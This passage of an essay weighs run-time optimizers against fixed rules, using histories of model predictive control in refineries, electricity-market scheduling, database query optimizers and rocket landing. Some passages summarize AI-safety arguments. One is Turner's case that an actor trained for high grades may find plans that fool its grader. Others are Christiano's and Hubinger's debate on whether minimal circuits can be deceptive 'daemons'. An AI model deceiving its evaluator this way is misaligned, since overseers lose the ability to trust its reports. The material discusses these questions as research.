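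For example, suppose true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If one option has an estimate of 3 with an error of 2, the estimate should shrink to a fifth, or 0.6. If a second has an estimate of 2 with an error of 1, it should shrink by half, to 1.0, so the second option is better. Shrinking estimates this way works only if someone knows roughly how large the errors are, and nobody has an error estimate for a flaw they haven't noticed.

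The curse also affects design-time optimization. An engineer who picks the best of ten thousand PID settings in a simulator will probably overrate the winner. But she can test it on a real heater for a month before selling the product. An embedded optimizer picks a new winner every hour and acts on it right away.

### Searches that exploit their scoring

Normally distributed errors are the mild case. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 hits a flaw that gives it an enormous score, so that a search picks such a plan whenever it finds one. The chance of finding one is about 0.1% in a search over ten plans, 10% over a thousand, and nearly 100% over a hundred thousand.

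Alex Turner, who wrote the LessWrong post on adversarial inputs, extends this worry into a general argument against building AI to maximize evaluations of plans. His example is a system with an actor that proposes plans and a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the actor is successfully trained to aim for high grades, a plan that fools the grader serves that aim as well as a plan that makes diamonds, and may be easier to find. Turner compares the actor to a child who cares only whether his mother would judge that he is working hard. That child has a reason to deceive her that a child who cares about working hard does not. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against such an actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

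This is a case against unlimited search but only weak support for fixed rules, because the planner Turner prefers still compares a few plans. Turner also expects the problem to be fairly mild when only a few actions are possible.

The heater, for instance, can do little damage even when its model is badly wrong. Suppose that in the model the walls don't leak heat and power is cheapest at two in the morning. The solver will schedule all of the morning's heating for two, because the model predicts that the heat will still be there at seven. The room cools, the controller measures the drop, and it adds more heat an hour later. The owner pays for a lot of wasted heat, but nothing worse happens because the controller keeps measuring and can only change the power. A PID controller would not make this mistake because it doesn't use a model.

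The same consideration helps explain why search does so well in board games. One commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* wrote that search generalizes only if the system can accurately work out its options, their consequences and how good those consequences are. A chess program knows the rules, so it can work out the first two exactly. The commenter noted that leading systems for the video games Dota and StarCraft, which had no exact simulator available to them, did not use the same kind of tree search.

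### Storing the answers in advance

An evaluator who has to approve a controller wants to know what it will do before anyone switches it on, which is hard if the controller computes its answers as it runs. Explicit MPC computes the answers in advance and stores them, like the table for the heater in the first section. *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* shows that when the model and limits are linear and the objective is quadratic, the best control is a piecewise linear function of the system's state. The possible states divide into regions with flat sides, and each region has its own linear formula. At run time the controller finds the region that contains the current state and evaluates its formula. This gives exactly the same control as the original MPC controller, so stability and performance are the same too.

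A heater that looks only one hour ahead makes a small example. Ignore leaks, let full power ($u = 1$) warm the room by two degrees an hour, and let the controller minimize $(T + 2u - 20)^2 + 0.8u$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u = 0.5\,(20 - T) - 0.1$, unless that value falls outside the heater's limits. The whole optimizer then reduces to three rows:

| Room temperature $T$ | Heater setting $u$ |
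|---|---|
| Below 17.8 °C | 1 |
| 17.8 to 19.8 °C | $0.5\,(20 - T) - 0.1$ |
| Above 19.8 °C | 0 |

The middle row is the proportional term of a PID controller, minus a constant for the price of power. There is no reason to search at run time on a problem this small.

The table grows because each region corresponds to one pattern of limits that the best plan reaches. The heater can be off, at full power or in between in each hour, which allows up to $3^6 = 729$ patterns for a six-hour plan and about 280 billion for a 24-hour one. Many of these patterns are never optimal, so real tables are smaller. Still, Jiang, Oravec and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control*, say that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of constraints in the worst case. Tøndel and Johansen (2002), in *Complexity Reduction in Explicit Linear Model Predictive Control*, describe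 a dramatic increase in both regions and offline computation as states, inputs and constraints are added. Jiang and colleagues add that run-time solvers often outperform the tables on larger systems.

As a compromise, Jiang and colleagues propose splitting a large problem into many small ones, storing a table for each, and having the controller run a fixed number of rounds to reconcile the separate answers. The controller always takes the same time and uses the same memory. Its answers are deliberately not quite optimal, but Jiang and colleagues proved a bound on how far from optimal they can be. In simulation the method scaled to systems with hundreds of states.

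Another drawback is that a table holds answers to only one problem. If the owner installs a stronger heater, someone has to recompute the table, whereas a solver needs only one new number in its model. Tables make most sense when the problem is small and stable and someone needs to check every answer beforehand, as with the tables used to keep aircraft from colliding.

### Does the smallest circuit ever search?

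Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem is never a learned optimizer, though they call the idea speculative. A boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, so it can't reuse the same gates to examine one candidate after another, and every step of a search needs its own gates. Keeping the circuit small therefore favors doing the work in advance and building in only the results.

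The conjecture grew out of a narrower question in Paul Christiano's *Open question*, which asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could be a "daemon", meaning a system that does its task well only because this serves some other goal. Christiano suspected it could not. A daemon uses gates to work out whether it should do the task well, and a smaller circuit could leave that step out. This is a good reason to expect that the smallest circuit won't scheme about whether to do the task. But the circuit may still need to search for the answer to the task itself.

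Evan Hubinger replies in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that if the tasks vary enough, the smallest circuit has to search. His example is tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data". A circuit could store a classifier for each possible set of training data, but every new set makes it larger. A learning algorithm, which searches for a good classifier, stays the same size. With invented numbers, if each stored classifier takes a thousand gates and the learner takes ten million, the learner is smaller once there are more than 10,000 sets. The budget model makes the same comparison, but with design effort instead of gates.

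A commenter objected that people use machine learning only because they don't know how to write a program that solves the problem directly, and that the direct program would be faster if someone could find it. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the minimum of any convex function. There are so many such functions that a table of answers would be enormous, and Hubinger found it hard to see what would beat a method like gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. The commenter agreed that a table wouldn't work there, but still expected the best solution to be a collection of very good heuristics.

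Neither of them proved their case. Another commenter noticed that Hubinger's formal proof never uses the premise that the circuit searches. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then some single combined task has the same problem. The claim that the smallest circuit will sometimes search rests on examples, such as the image classifiers and convex functions, which seem fairly convincing. Some tasks also require search, since a circuit that has to simulate any program it is given will run an optimizer when given one.

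The result would be different for the shortest program, because a program can loop. A program could get through one long maze by listing every turn, but a general maze solver may be shorter. A designer who wanted only the shortest program might therefore end up with an optimizer that can solve every maze. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that pressure to keep a system's description short favors optimizers, while pressure to make the system fast works against them. So a solver suits a controller with little memory and an hour to compute, while a table suits one with plenty of memory and a millisecond to act.

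### Counting the situations

Whether run-time search beats a fixed rule depends heavily on the number of distinct situations, and AI researchers argued in 1989 about how large that number usually is. Some of them had proposed "universal plans", fixed rules that assign an action to every situation a robot might meet. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected that a robot with $n$ yes-or-no sensors can be in $2^n$ situations, which is about a billion for thirty sensors. There are vastly more possible rules than small circuits, so almost every rule needs a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Ginsberg concluded that robots need to do some thinking at run time, though he accepted fixed rules for activities like walking and for all the reasonably likely situations.

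His example was a robot that has to stack nine labeled blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 9!, or 362,880, ways. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument applies to arbitrary rules, and that useful rules are not arbitrary. By the same argument, vision would be impossible, because an arbitrary function of a million pixels needs an absurdly large circuit.

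Chapman then built Blockhead, in which a circuit of 152 gates controls a simple visual system. It copied a stack in a world of 45 blocks, which have about $10^{56}$ arrangements, and it could act correctly in all of them. Blockhead finds the next block it needs, moves whatever is on top of it onto the table, and puts the block in place. It never compares plans. The demonstration favored fixed rules a little, because the visual system read the positions of the blocks straight from the simulator. Chapman accepted that many tasks require planning.

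Some problems probably have no such shortcut. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* made up a game in which two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of text. After each turn, the hash function SHA-256 scrambles the string beyond recognition, and after ten turns the first bit of the result decides the winner. No heuristic seems to help, but a search of the 1,024 possible endings finds the best move. If the game always starts from an empty string, somebody can search once and store the answers, but if it starts from a random string, there are far too many possible games to store.

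Jonsson and Backstrom proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* that some planning problems have no universal plan that is small, fast and sure to reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, as complexity theorists widely believe. It turns logic puzzles into planning problems, so that a small, fast plan would also solve every puzzle of a given size. The task is easy if one of these requirements is dropped. A giant decision tree is fast, while a planner that finds the shortest route to the goal, takes one step and then plans again, much as MPC does, is small but can be very slow.

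Advocates of search can sometimes use the theorem, but it applies to search too, because a planner that has to answer quickly can't guarantee success on all these problems either. Fixed rules and planners both have to give something up on the hardest problems, and the theorem doesn't establish which gives up less on the problems engineers face in practice.

A fixed rule is better when situations are few or similar, when the controller must act quickly, or when the model a search would use is poor. Run-time search is better when many situations need different responses, provided there is time to compute and a good way to predict and score the consequences. Researchers have measured how training trades off against search in some board games, but we can't determine from theory how common each kind of problem is.

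The main obstacle is that nobody can just count the distinct situations. Hubinger and colleagues admit that their definition of $N$ is vague, because an environment can be divided into situations at several levels. Two situations count as different if no single compact rule covers both, and usually the only way to find out is to look for such a rule. The block-stacking problem seemed to have an enormous number of situations until Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead.

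## Adoption histories in four industries

Oil refineries, electricity markets, databases and rocket landings all came to rely on embedded optimizers. Because all four are successes, the timing of adoption is better evidence than the fact of adoption, which is weak evidence about why engineers had avoided optimizers. If they held back because they could not make optimizers reliable, an optimizer should spread after somebody removes a specific obstacle, and its users should then keep it.

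### Refineries and chemical plants

Model predictive control (MPC) was described in print about a decade before anyone ran a plant with it. According to Qin and Badgwell's *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (2003), Propoi described a moving-horizon controller in 1963, and a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus set out the full loop of measuring and replanning. Engineers at Shell Oil first used their own version in 1973. In 1976 Richalet and colleagues presented another, which they had used on a refinery column, a power plant's steam generator and a PVC plant. They reported that it gained $150,000 a year on the column and saved $220,000 a year in energy at the PVC plant.

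Before MPC, plants coordinated their PID loops with hand-designed logic, such as selectors that pass on the higher of two signals. Engineers also had a more sophisticated fixed rule, the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, which grew out of Kalman's work in the early 1960s. An engineer works out the best gains in advance, and the installed controller only estimates the state of the system and multiplies it by those gains. LQG became a standard approach in many fields, including aerospace, but had little effect on refineries.

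Qin and Badgwell give several reasons why the process industries made little use of LQG. A process unit is usually most profitable when run right at several of its limits, which LQG theory mostly left out. Units also differ, so modeling each one from physics and chemistry was rarely worth the money. But Qin and Badgwell suspect that culture mattered most, since technicians and control engineers in the industry either had not come across LQG or thought it impractical. The cultural reason supports the habit explanation, although the need to run at limits is also evidence that search had a real advantage here.

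Suppose a reactor is more profitable the hotter it runs but has to stay below 500 °C, and the operators set the target temperature three standard deviations below that limit. If the standard deviation is 4 °C, the target is 488 °C. A controller that halves the variation lets them raise the target to 494 °C. Richalet and colleagues argued in the 1970s that steadier control isn't worth much in itself, and that the profit comes from moving the target closer to the limit.

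Limits are also what turned Shell's controller into an optimizer that searches at run time. Let $\Delta u$ be the planned valve moves, $r$ the desired temperatures, $y_0$ the temperatures that the model predicts if nobody touches the valves, and $A$ a matrix that describes how temperatures respond to the valves. Shell's original method minimizes

$$\|r - y_0 - A\,\Delta u\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta u\|^2$$

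where $\lambda$ discourages large moves. Without limits, the answer is

$$\Delta u = (A^{T}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{T}\,(r - y_0)$$

Everything in front of $(r - y_0)$ is constant, so an engineer can compute it once and store only the part that gives the first move. This version of MPC was therefore a fixed rule. But a valve can't open past its limit, and which valves are at their limits changes as the plant runs. In 1980 Prett and Gillette described a version that added an equation whenever a valve came close to a limit, so the computer had to redo part of the calculation at each step. By 1983 Shell's engineers had written all the limits into one optimization problem, which a standard solver solved again at each step.

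Limited computing power had been only part of the obstacle. Refinery controllers run about once a minute, so even a slow computer has some time to finish each calculation. The industry also developed ways to fit a model to test data from the plant, which made models much cheaper. In the inequality from the second section, both the modeling cost $M$ and the computing cost $C$ fell.

Engineers also didn't wait for proofs of stability. When Qin and Badgwell surveyed vendors in 1999, no commercial controller made full use of the known methods for guaranteeing stability, and practitioners did not consider stability a serious problem. An engineer would simulate a new controller, then check its predictions against the running plant before letting it act. Some products switch themselves off when a critical measurement fails, leaving the PID loops underneath to control the plant. Being able to test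 an optimizer this easily probably gave engineers much of the assurance that has to come from a proof in other fields.

Vendors reported more than 4,600 applications through 1999, roughly twice as many as in 1995. Of those that Qin and Badgwell could assign to an industry, 67% were in refining. These counts are rough because one "application" might control a single variable, while the largest controlled 603 outputs by adjusting 283 inputs. A vendor might count an engine controller once after selling thousands of copies, and the totals leave out controllers that licensees such as ExxonMobil installed themselves. Some of the growth came from adding two vendors to the survey.

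The main problem with testing the retention prediction is that vendors counted the controllers they had installed, not the ones that plants still had switched on. The counts show that adoption took decades and was speeding up, but an industry can keep buying a technology while some of its plants stop using it. Retention looks good at the industry level. A 2011 review of the process industries by Craig, Aldrich and colleagues described MPC as standard in several of them.

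They also found that PID still dominated most applications, because it works reasonably well, generally needs no model and is easy to tune. MPC had not replaced it. In the plants that Qin and Badgwell describe, one optimizer sets targets for the whole plant daily, another sets them for each unit hourly, MPC runs every minute, and PID loops run every second. MPC took over only the layer that coordinates the loops, where many limits interact. (The control engineer Sigurd Skogestad argues that simpler components could handle much of that layer too.)

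Computing remained a barrier for much longer on machines that needed faster control. Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013), in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*, wrote that MPC's computing demands ruled it out where a controller had to respond very quickly or run on cheap, low-power hardware. They designed circuits for low-end programmable chips that could solve small MPC problems more than a million times a second, about 60 million times as often as a refinery controller. Their method relied partly on accepting moderately accurate answers, which are often good enough for control. When only the inputs had limits, they could also calculate in advance how many iterations would be enough. Limits on the system's state weakened that guarantee.

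Factories have been slow to adopt MPC. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (Gracia, Krupa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rugged computers that run much industrial equipment have mostly been used for PID and simple logic. Gracia and colleagues ran an advanced form of MPC on one of these computers, a standard Siemens model, to control a simulated chemical reactor. Each solution took up to a few seconds, although MPC problems can take milliseconds on ordinary computers. They used repeated simulation, rather than a proof, to put statistical bounds on how badly the controller would violate its limits and how many iterations it would need. This fits the explanation that engineers could not make optimizers reliable, but it also shows how long a barrier can last after researchers have found a way around it.

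### Electricity markets

Every day, the operator of an electricity market decides which power plants will run in each hour of the next day. Engineers call this unit commitment. Starting a plant costs money before it sells any power, and many plants have to stay on for hours once they start, so the operator can't decide each hour separately. By the mid-2000s, PJM, which runs a large wholesale market in the eastern United States, was scheduling more than 1,100 generating units, which meant over 26,000 on-or-off decisions for a single day.

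The simplest method is a priority list, which ranks power plants by cost and switches them on in that order until they cover demand. This is close to a fixed rule. *Reinforcement Learning and Tree Search Methods for the Unit Commitment Problem* (2022) explains that the list did not guarantee a good schedule, while dynamic programming, an early alternative, could take too long on large systems. Utilities therefore turned to Lagrangian relaxation, which was widely used during the 1990s and 2000s and produced cheaper schedules than priority lists.

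Lagrangian relaxation is itself an optimizer. Let $c_{g,t}$ be the cost of running plant $g$ in hour $t$, $p_{g,t}$ its output and $D_t$ the demand. The plants' decisions depend on one another only because their total output has to equal demand. The method drops that requirement and instead pays each plant a price $\lambda_t$ for its power:

$$\min \; \sum_g \sum_t \bigl(c_{g,t} - \lambda_t\,p_{g,t}\bigr) + \sum_t \lambda_t D_t$$

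Now the computer can plan each plant separately, which is easy. It then adjusts the prices and repeats until supply roughly matches demand.

The method has a weakness because plants are either on or off. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts and there are two identical 100-megawatt plants. Any price that makes one worth starting also makes the other worth starting, so the method tends to propose 200 megawatts or nothing. An extra rule then has to correct the schedule.

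Mixed-integer programming (MIP) handles the on-or-off decisions directly. The solver first allows a plant to be, say, 40% on. This makes the problem much easier, and the solution costs no more than the best real schedule, so it gives a lower bound on that schedule's cost. The solver then splits the problem in two, with the plant on in one half and off in the other, and keeps splitting. It discards any branch whose lower bound is higher than the cost of a schedule it has already found. Modern solvers also add "cutting planes", extra constraints that rule out fractional solutions without ruling out any real schedule.

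Researchers had MIP by around 1970, about when they developed Lagrangian relaxation, according to *Solver Choice in the SEM*, a comparison by SEMO, the Irish electricity market operator. MIP's computing requirements limited its use. Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren write in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* that Lagrangian relaxation had until recently been the only practical method at the scale of a whole market. MIP solvers could not have handled their 276-unit New England test problem ten years earlier.

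We can say fairly precisely what changed, because Streiffert, Philbrick and Ott, who built and introduced PJM's new system, published test results. They cite an experiment that ran successive versions of a commercial solver, CPLEX, on the same small problem and an ordinary PC:

| CPLEX version | Seconds | Branches examined |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1,687 | 15,637 |
| 4.0 | 2,285 | 19,789 |
| 5.0 | 1,700 | 18,488 |
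| 6.0 | 1,253 | 22,258 |
| 6.5 | 98 | 281 |

Version 6.5, which introduced much better cutting planes and other techniques, was about 17 times as fast as version 3.0 on identical hardware. Streiffert and colleagues then tried a realistic problem with 593 units over 48 hours. Version 7.1 ran for half an hour without getting within the required 0.1% of the best possible cost. Version 9.0 reached that threshold in 386 seconds on the same machine.

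PJM began talking to software vendors about MIP in late 2002 and put it into production in August 2004. Its old method, Lagrangian relaxation, had been adequate for the original market, but PJM expected the market to more than double in size and wanted to model transmission lines and complicated gas plants more accurately. Each new kind of constraint could require months of work on the old algorithm (ramp limits alone had produced a research literature), whereas with MIP an engineer could usually just write the constraint down. PJM switched partly because its problem got harder and partly because the better optimizer was easier to maintain.

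On the old kind of problem, MIP had little advantage. In a day-ahead case with 885 units, Streiffert and colleagues report that the two methods' results differed by only $5,682, or 0.003%. The totals they print differ by about $44,000, in favor of the old method, but that is still only 0.02%. In a harder seven-day case, the old method could not improve on a $119 million schedule, while MIP found one for $99.9 million, 16% less. They caution that the gap is usually much smaller and that a more sophisticated version of the old method might have done better.

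Other American operators followed. Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson (2018), in *On Mixed Integer Programming Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem*, describe a general move to MIP that started with PJM. They were still working on faster versions fourteen years after PJM's launch, which is decent evidence that operators kept using MIP.

The reported savings are less certain. FERC (2011), the US energy regulator, reported an estimate by California's operator that MIP was saving it $52 million a year. About $27 million came from adopting MIP, and the other $25 million came from making the solver search until it got closer to the best possible schedule. The second saving is good evidence that more search was worthwhile. Knueven and colleagues cite an estimate for the whole country of $5 billion a year, nearly a hundred times as much. California is a large market, so the two estimates probably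 count different things.

The figures for MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, are even harder to use because nobody has separated out the solver's share of the savings. INFORMS (2011), a professional society for operations research, gave MISO a prize and reported savings of $2.1 to $3.0 billion from 2007 through 2010. MISO uses MIP to decide which plants run, but those savings come from the region's new markets as a whole, including better use of existing plants and power lines.

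Opacity did not prevent any of this. SEMO notes that people in the Irish market largely saw the scheduling software as a black box, and Lagrangian relaxation was no less opaque than MIP. In one respect MIP was easier to trust, because the solver reports how far its schedule could be from the best one. Streiffert and colleagues thought this mattered because power companies review the results and would not accept a schedule even 1% worse than the best.

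An individual power company may still have reason to complain. Sioshansi and colleagues used Lagrangian relaxation to compute eleven schedules, all within 2% of the lowest total cost. Compared with the lowest-cost schedule, each one changed the profits of 109 to 141 of the 276 units. MIP removes the problem only if the solver finds the exact optimum, and market operators stop it before then to save time. Particular plants can still earn very different amounts under a schedule whose total cost is within a tiny fraction of a percent of the lowest. Market operators adopted MIP anyway because they had to minimize total cost.

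They also kept much of the work outside the optimizer. Knueven and colleagues report that operators have up to three hours to produce a schedule but want the solver to finish in 10 to 15 minutes. They use the rest of the time to check the input data, test the schedule against a more realistic model of the grid, and calculate prices. The solver is given only a small subset of the limits on transmission lines and a simplified version of the physics. People and other software have time to catch an optimizer's mistakes when it works a day ahead, but not when it controls a falling rocket.

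### Databases

In the early 1970s, a programmer retrieving data from a large database usually had to write the route to it, for example by finding a customer's record, following a pointer to the first order, and then stepping through the orders one by one. Charles Bachman, who had designed an early system of this kind, called the programmer a navigator in his 1973 Turing Award lecture. Edgar Codd, a researcher at IBM, had already proposed in 1970 that users should describe the data they wanted and let the machine find the route. The two sides argued for years, with critics of Codd's relational databases doubting that a program could choose routes as well as a skilled programmer who knew the data, especially on the slow computers of the time.

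In 1979, Patricia Selinger and colleagues at IBM published what became the standard answer. Their optimizer uses statistics such as the size of each table to estimate how much work different ways of running a query would take, and picks the one that takes the least. Ten tables can be combined one after another in $10!$, or about 3.6 million, orders, but they form only 1,023 groups. The optimizer works up from small groups and keeps only the way of combining each group that takes the least work, plus a few others that leave the data in a useful order, so it doesn't have to evaluate every order. The Viterbi algorithm avoids checking every message in much the same way.

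Companies were selling relational databases by the early 1980s, and over roughly the next decade these became the usual choice for new business software. Much of the appeal was that programs no longer broke or became very slow whenever somebody reorganized the data. In terms of the budget model in the third section, a hand-written route suits one arrangement of the data, while an optimizer can handle arrangements that did not exist when the programmer wrote the query.

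Among these histories, Oracle's database comes closest to a direct comparison between a fixed rule and an optimizer. Its early versions used a fixed ranking of methods to choose how to run each query. In 1992 Oracle added an optimizer that estimated how much work each method would take. It kept both for about a decade, then stopped supporting the ranking. Users had plenty of time to go back to the ranking if the optimizer was worse. This counts against the explanation that optimizers are worse, although Oracle also chose to put its development effort into the optimizer.

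A database query optimizer's mistakes do unusually little harm, because every plan it considers returns the same correct data and a bad choice only wastes time. It does make bad choices. Suppose 1% of a company's customers live in Paris and 2% live in France. An optimizer that treats the two facts as independent will expect 0.02% of customers to live in Paris, France, when the true figure is 1%, fifty times as many. It may then pick a plan that is fast for a handful of records but very slow for thousands.

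Many databases therefore let programmers overrule the optimizer with hints. Some navigational systems also survive, including IBM's IMS, which banks still use. Even when an optimizer chooses the query plan, the database often stores and reuses it, so a query that runs thousands of times a day may follow the same plan until something triggers a new search.

### Landing a rocket

The Apollo lunar module steered much of its final descent with a formula. The formula calculated the acceleration to aim for from the module's position, velocity and time to go, without comparing trajectories. This works well for a lander with fuel to spare and a wide area to land in. A returning Falcon 9 booster has little fuel left and has to land on a pad or a ship.

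An optimizer can look for the trajectory that uses the least fuel, but the engine makes the problem awkward. Once lit, it can't throttle down to zero, so the thrust $T$ has to satisfy

$$\rho_1 \le \|T\| \le \rho_2$$

with $\rho_1$ above zero. Full thrust to the left and full thrust to the right are both allowed, but their average, no thrust, is not. The set of allowed thrusts is therefore not convex, and a solver could get stuck on a poor trajectory or take too long to find a good one.

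Behçet Açıkmeşe and Scott Ploen, then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published a way around this in 2007. They introduced an extra variable $\Gamma$ and replaced the constraint with

$$\|T\| \le \Gamma, \qquad \rho_1 \le \Gamma \le \rho_2$$

and charged for fuel according to $\Gamma$. The new problem is convex in its thrust constraints, but it seems to allow cheating, because a trajectory could pay for thrust $\Gamma$ and produce less. They proved that under certain conditions the best trajectory never does this. Its thrust always equals $\Gamma$, so the best answer to the easy problem is also the best answer to the real one. After a further change of variables and a small approximation to handle the rocket's falling mass, a standard solver can find that answer in a limited number of steps.

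SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015, eight years after the proof. Lars Blackmore, who worked on the landings, wrote in 2016 that the rocket solved a convex optimization problem on board, using solver code generated specifically for that problem. SpaceX has since landed boosters hundreds of times. It has probably kept an optimizer, but this can't be confirmed because the company publishes little about its current software.

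The proof addresses one risk, that the solver will return a bad trajectory or none at all while the rocket is falling. It doesn't protect against a gust of wind, a wrong model or an engine that fails to light, and the 2007 version ignored air resistance. The optimizer only plans the path, and faster control loops still have to keep the rocket pointing the right way.

It's also unclear how much the proof affected anyone's decision to fly. Rocket companies had been discarding boosters after every launch, so a failed landing mostly destroyed something SpaceX would have lost anyway. The company could test its guidance on real flights once the payload was safely on its way to orbit. NASA had much more to lose with its Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. It largely reused the descent system that had landed the Curiosity rover in 2012, with guidance derived from Apollo's, even though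 the convex method came from the same laboratory. That fits the prediction about stakes, but NASA may also have chosen the system because it had already worked on Mars.

### What the dates can show

| Optimizer | Method available | First operational use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC in refineries | 1967 | 1973 | 6 years |
| MIP in electricity markets | about 1970 | 2004 | about 34 years |
| Query optimizers | 1979 | early 1980s | a few years |
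| Landing by convex optimization | 2007 | 2015 | 8 years |

The order of events fits the inability explanation in all four cases. The delay was longest for MIP, for which computing was the most serious obstacle, and shortest for query optimizers, whose mistakes did the least harm. But the starting dates are debatable. Counting from Codd's proposal in 1970 would add about nine years to the delay for databases. The delays also cover only the time to first use, and MPC took roughly another 25 years to reach 4,600 applications.

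The fact that optimizers were adopted after computing improved is weak evidence by itself, because computers got faster every year from 1970 to 2015 and any adoption in that period would have followed an improvement. The electricity case is more convincing because the improvement was sudden and specific. Solvers that had failed on market-sized problems began to succeed, and within a few years PJM was using one. That timing would be quite a coincidence if better solvers had been irrelevant.

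Choosing the cases with hindsight causes a more basic problem, the survivorship bias described in the second section. If engineers in ninety out of a hundred industries tried a reliable optimizer and went back to a fixed rule, a search for industries that now depend on optimizers would find only the other ten, and in all ten adoption would have followed a technical advance. So these histories can show that engineers sometimes avoided optimizers because they could not make them reliable, but not how often. To find out how often, we need cases where engineers turned down a working optimizer.

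We also can't tell from the adoption dates whether faster computing or greater trust persuaded people to use optimizers, because the two are hard to separate. A faster solver can run more tests before anyone relies on it, and it has more time to spare when a problem turns out to be difficult. Better MIP solvers gave market operators both cheaper schedules and a tighter bound on how far those schedules were from the best. Convex optimization likewise made landing calculations both faster and easier to prove things about.

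Comparing industries that had access to the same computers helps a little in answering the question. Chemical plants took longer than refineries to adopt MPC, according to Qin and Badgwell, although vendors sold much the same software to both. Craig and colleagues think that a few well-publicized successes were enough to make advanced control standard in the cement industry, and that many other plants run below their potential because nobody there knows what it can do. In pharmaceuticals, a company that changed how it controlled a licensed production process used to need a new certification, which effectively locked the process in place until US regulators changed their approach. Faster chips would not have removed this obstacle, but it discouraged new PID loops as well as new optimizers.

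## Cases in which engineers declined an available optimizer

The best evidence that optimizers are often the worse design would be cases where engineers had a working optimizer but chose a fixed rule. Process plants are the obvious place to look, because vendors have sold model predictive control (MPC) since about 1980 and most control loops still don't use it.

### Simple controllers in process plants

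*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defends the usual alternative to an optimizer, in which engineers link PID loops using a few standard parts, such as cascade control, where one controller sets the target for another.

Suppose an engineer wants to keep the level in a tank steady by adjusting a valve on the outlet. Nobody knows exactly how much liquid the valve passes at a given opening, but the pipe has a flow meter. In a cascade, a slow controller measures the level and sets a target flow of, say, 10 liters a second. A fast controller then opens the valve until the meter reads 10. If the valve clogs a little and passes only 8, the fast controller opens it further before the level has changed much. The engineer can tune the fast controller and then the slow one on the running plant, without a model of the valve.

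To use the flow meter, model predictive control (MPC) needs a model that relates the flow to the level, as well as a model of the valve. The engineer also has to decide how much weight MPC should give the valve model relative to the meter, and Skogestad says it isn't clear how to do this well. In practice, engineers who want MPC here install the fast flow controller first and use MPC only to set that controller's target.

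Skogestad lists seven shortcomings of MPC, in what he expects is their order of importance to users:

1. It needs a model of how all its variables change over time, which is costly to build and maintain.
2. It handles cascades, fixed ratios between flows, and the integral term of PID only indirectly and with a lot of work.
3. A new plant usually has no such model when it starts up, so it needs a simpler control system anyway. Engineers then consider MPC only if the simpler system performs badly.
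4. It is hard to tune, because it optimizes all the variables at once.
5. Large problems take a long time to solve.
6. It deals with errors in its model in an ad hoc way.
7. It estimates the state of the plant separately from choosing what to do, which is optimal only for linear systems with a correct model.

Faster computers help with the fifth and do little about the others.

He also thinks MPC is usually better, and often simpler, when a plant's variables interact strongly, when the process is very nonlinear, or when many inputs have to work together to control one output. He thinks the same when something about the future is known in advance, as with a heater that has to warm a room by seven.

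He does not list handling limits on valves and temperatures among MPC's advantages, though it was a major reason refineries adopted MPC. He argues that simple parts such as selectors can handle most of these limits. His evidence includes a 1996 study by Ricker on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a research benchmark. Ricker found that separate PID loops handled limits better than nonlinear MPC did, because the plant had too many competing goals and special cases for a conventional MPC formulation. The study covered only one simulated plant, and its software is now thirty years old.

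Two of Skogestad's arguments would apply even to a perfect solver. One is that engineers often have very little information. A company needs a workable control strategy before it starts the detailed design of a plant, when it may have little more than a flowsheet. At that stage, an engineer can already see that holding the flows of two liquids in a fixed ratio will keep the viscosity of their mixture constant, without the viscosity formula that an optimizer would need.

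The other is fragility. The control theorist John Doyle described highly optimized systems as "robust yet fragile": they cope well with the disturbances their designers planned for but can fail badly under others. Skogestad thinks simple controllers are less fragile because they rely more on measurements and less on a model, and are easier to correct after a surprise. He admits that the justification is more philosophical than mathematical. Like the optimizer's curse, fragility also affects fixed rules that were optimized at design time.

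In *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world*, Hägglund and Guzmán add that plant staff generally know how to retune a PID loop, whereas retuning other controllers often requires outside consultants. They also argue that PID is close to optimal for single loops. In one comparison they cite, more complicated linear controllers never reduced the error by more than 50% on any of 124 simulated processes. Calling that "close" seems generous, and a refinery that runs near its limits might pay a lot for a 50% reduction.

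Engineers decline MPC in process plants mainly because of the cost of the model, and secondarily because they don't need MPC. Skogestad reports that new MPC applications in the process industries still mostly use linear models and algorithms that vendors developed in the 1980s and 1990s, although researchers have spent thirty years improving the solvers. If slow or unreliable solvers had been the main obstacle, those improvements should have made more difference.

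Better technology could still change the answer by making models cheaper to build and maintain. If an AI system could build a model from a plant's records and keep it accurate, the first and third shortcomings would mostly disappear. But Skogestad also suggests that machine learning could propose good arrangements of simple controllers from a flowsheet, so more capable AI would improve both optimizers and simple control systems.

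### Choosing software versions without a solver

Most programs use modules that other people wrote, which use further modules, and each module comes in many versions. A package manager picks a version of each. If module authors can set any rules about which versions work together, finding a combination that satisfies all the rules is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Many package managers therefore contain a solver that searches through combinations.

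The developers of the programming language Go had already built a conventional package manager, Dep, which, according to Go's proposal document, followed the lead of Rust's package manager, Cargo. In *Minimal Version Selection*, Cox (2018) then proposed a scheme that needs no solver. A module may state only the minimum version of each module it needs, and every newer version has to work wherever an older one did. A new version that breaks compatibility counts as a different module.

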